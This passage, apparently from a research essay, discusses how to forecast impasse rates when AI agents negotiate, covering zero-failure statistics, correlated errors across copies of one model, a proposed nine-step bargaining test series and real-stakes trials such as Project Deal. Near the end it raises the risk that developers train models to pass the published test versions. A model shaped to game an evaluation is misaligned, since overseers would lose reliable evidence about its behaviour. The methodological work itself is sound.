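The 63% figure assumes the worst failure rate that the test leaves reasonably open, so it is not the best forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that such cautious limits can backfire when people use them in further predictions. If we instead start by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then update on the 300 agreements, the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 standoffs is 25%. Another common starting point, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, makes it 13%. Statisticians regard both starting points as neutral, yet one forecast is nearly twice the other, so it is better to use any relevant evidence about similar systems.

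*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up cautious limits makes the problem worse. If a researcher tests ten equally common types of dispute 300 times each and sees no failures, the limit for each type is 1%, and so is the average of the ten limits. But the limit for the overall rate, based on all 3,000 agreements, is only 0.1%.

Researchers can run far more trials with AI models than surgeons can with patients. They would need about 5,800 trials without an impasse to be reasonably confident that the chance of any impasse in 100 independent standoffs was below 5%. Running that many would be expensive but possible, though the trials would still have to resemble the standoffs.

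Researchers can also estimate how likely each dispute is to fail, instead of recording only whether it failed once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of a set of requests was to draw a harmful answer from a model, even if the model usually refused. They then took the ten riskiest requests, fitted a line to how their risk rose with rarity, and extended it to estimate the highest risk in a much larger set. With 900 requests, they predicted the highest risk among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts.

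A researcher could do the same for bargaining by replaying each of several hundred disputes many times, recording how often each one fails, and extrapolating to the most dangerous dispute in 50,000. But Jones and colleagues assume that test and real requests come from the same distribution. Their method can make up for a small sample, but not for a test that leaves out threats or deadlines.

### Many copies of one model

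The 63% figure also assumes that failures are independent. If one developer's model handles all 100 standoffs, a single weakness could affect every one of them. For example, all the copies might misread the same news report on the same morning. The extreme cases look like this when each standoff has a 1% risk:

| | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
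| Failures are independent | 1 | 63% | Less than one in a million |
| All copies fail together | 1 | 1% | 1% |

Dependence between impasses makes both quiet years and disastrous years more likely, especially disastrous ones. A port can probably cope with one blocked berth a year, but a hundred blocked berths on one day could stop a country's trade. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) attributes the general concern about dependence to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that institutions lose the benefit of having many decision-makers when all of those decision-makers rely on the same model.

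Real copies fall between these extremes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of small models bet on which of two answers to a question was true. They measured how closely the copies' errors matched, using a correlation ρ that is 1 if the copies always err together and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The effective number of independent forecasters among N copies is:

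N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten copies whose errors have a correlation of about 0.70 are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Forty copies were worth little more than ten. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.40) than between copies of one model (0.68), but ten models with a correlation of 0.40 would still be equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones.

A common kind of training is part of the cause. Developers show a model pairs of answers and reward it for favouring the one people prefer, and in one small model this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Buying models from several companies may therefore help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found widespread correlation across more than 350 models, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting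 providers or model families can overstate how independent a group of models is.

All these results come from question answering, and nobody has measured the equivalent correlation for impasses. There is some reason to expect one, because *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites evidence that similarly trained agents can converge on correlated strategies when they negotiate. Similarity may help the two sides of a single dispute agree, as it did in Potter and colleagues' demand games, but also make impasses in separate disputes more likely to occur together.

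Correlation between trials also weakens the laboratory evidence. Suppose the 300 trials without a failure came from running 30 scenarios ten times each. If outcomes within a scenario were as closely correlated as the errors in Begin and colleagues' study, each set of ten would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent trials. The 300 trials would then be equivalent to roughly 41 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about 7%.

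### A series of experiments from game to crisis

Existing experiments differ in so many ways at once that nobody can tell why their rates differ. A better series would start with the demand game and add one feature at a time:

1. Two models divide 100 points, and both get nothing if their demands clash.
2. The fallbacks become unequal, at 60 and 10.
3. Each side knows only its own fallback.
4. An impasse leads to a fight that costs both sides points.
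5. The same pair meets repeatedly, with no known end.
6. Either side can break a deal.
7. One side grows stronger from round to round.
8. Both sides know which round will be the last.
9. The payoffs stay the same, but the prompt describes a dispute over airspace.

The models, their settings and the rest of their instructions would stay the same across versions. Downloadable models suit this best because the developer cannot change or withdraw a copy that researchers already have. Each version of the game would run with and without messages, to show whether the effect of messages reverses and at which step. Some runs should also add just one of the later features to the plain game, since a deadline, for example, may matter only when deals can be broken.

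Running 200 independent games for each combination of nine versions and two message conditions takes 3,600 games per pair of models. Six models make 21 pairs, including each model with itself, so the total is 75,600 games. That is about five times the number of negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues ran, though many of these games would last longer.

Before each step, the researchers would publish three predictions, using only the results so far:

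- Level: the impasse rate will be between, say, 15% and 25%.
- Ranking: model A will fail more often than model B against the same opponents.
- Direction: messages will lower the rate.

Forecasters should compare their forecasts of the impasse rate with a forecast that it will stay the same. If they cannot beat that baseline from one step to the next, they have no basis for forecasting the level in a real crisis. They would also make eight predictions after the first version about whether the rate will rise or fall. Coin tosses would get seven or more of these right only 3.5% of the time.

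Existing benchmarks offer a comparison for bargaining rankings. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of AI agents on six benchmarks, in which the correlation between rankings on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two agents on one benchmark would also be better on another between 61% and 83% of the time. Bargaining rankings that identified the better agent no more than 61% of the time would be little help to a port authority.

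The researchers should record every offer and payoff as well as the impasses. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents with similar total gains could behave differently. Language models made cautious offers and accepted most of those they received, while agents programmed to maximise their gains often refused. A language model and a programmed agent could look alike in the first version of the series but differ sharply once refusal led to a fight. The researchers should also specify which models, tasks and settings each prediction covers, following *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

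### Checking the predictions where losses are small

The next step is to test the predictions on agents whose deals have real consequences but limited losses. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that AI agents are already negotiating supplier contracts. A company could have its agents bargain with simulated suppliers, publish a forecast of the impasse rate in real negotiations, and then let the same agents negotiate real contracts for office supplies, with a cap on losses.

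Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows that such a trial is practical. Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, who gave their agents instructions beforehand but could not step in. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, but the employees exchanged goods in only one. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in that market and in one of the other three. Researchers could use a similar pair to compare real stakes with imaginary ones, as long as the agents in each market were told whether its deals would count.

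The project has no impasse rate. The employees listed more than 500 items, but an unsold item doesn't necessarily indicate an impasse, because it may never have attracted a buyer, or no price may have suited both sides. To measure impasse, Anthropic would have needed to record each pair of agents that negotiated and the limits their owners had set.

Project Deal gives some reason to doubt that the effect of instructions in the laboratory carries over to other settings. Selfish instructions greatly increased impasses between the driving agents, but in Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold. The models, tasks and wording were different, so this is not clear evidence that the laboratory effect fails to transfer. However, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which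 agents traded real books. After rerunning each market dozens of times, it found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Nobody can responsibly run a trial like these with missiles, so a forecast for defence systems would always depend on at least one extrapolation that no experiment has tested.

### The case against trying

Even a flawless series might describe only obsolete systems. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that when the things researchers study change quickly, the age of a finding can be a large source of error. He was writing about social science in the age of the internet, but AI models change even faster. The systems in a future standoff may have different training, tools and orders from any that exist now. If so, the mark in Pearl and Bareinboim's diagram would point directly at how the agents decide, and results from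 today's models could not support a forecast.

Publishing the series could also make it less useful, because developers might train their models to do well on the nine versions. A low impasse rate would then be evidence only of that training.

These objections are strong against a forecast for a crisis several years away, but weaker against one for next month about a model that a port has already installed and written instructions for. Once researchers have built the series, they can repeat it with new disputes whenever the model or its instructions change. They can also measure how quickly their results go out of date by using results from one version to predict the next and recording how the errors grow. If messages reduced impasse in five successive generations of models, it would be reasonable to predict that they would do so in the sixth, even if the impasse rate itself had changed every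 time.

A defence ministry would also be unable to obtain its rival's system or orders, so it could test its own system only against a range of substitutes. It might learn which kinds of opponent its system tends to clash with, but it would still have to guess which kind it was facing.
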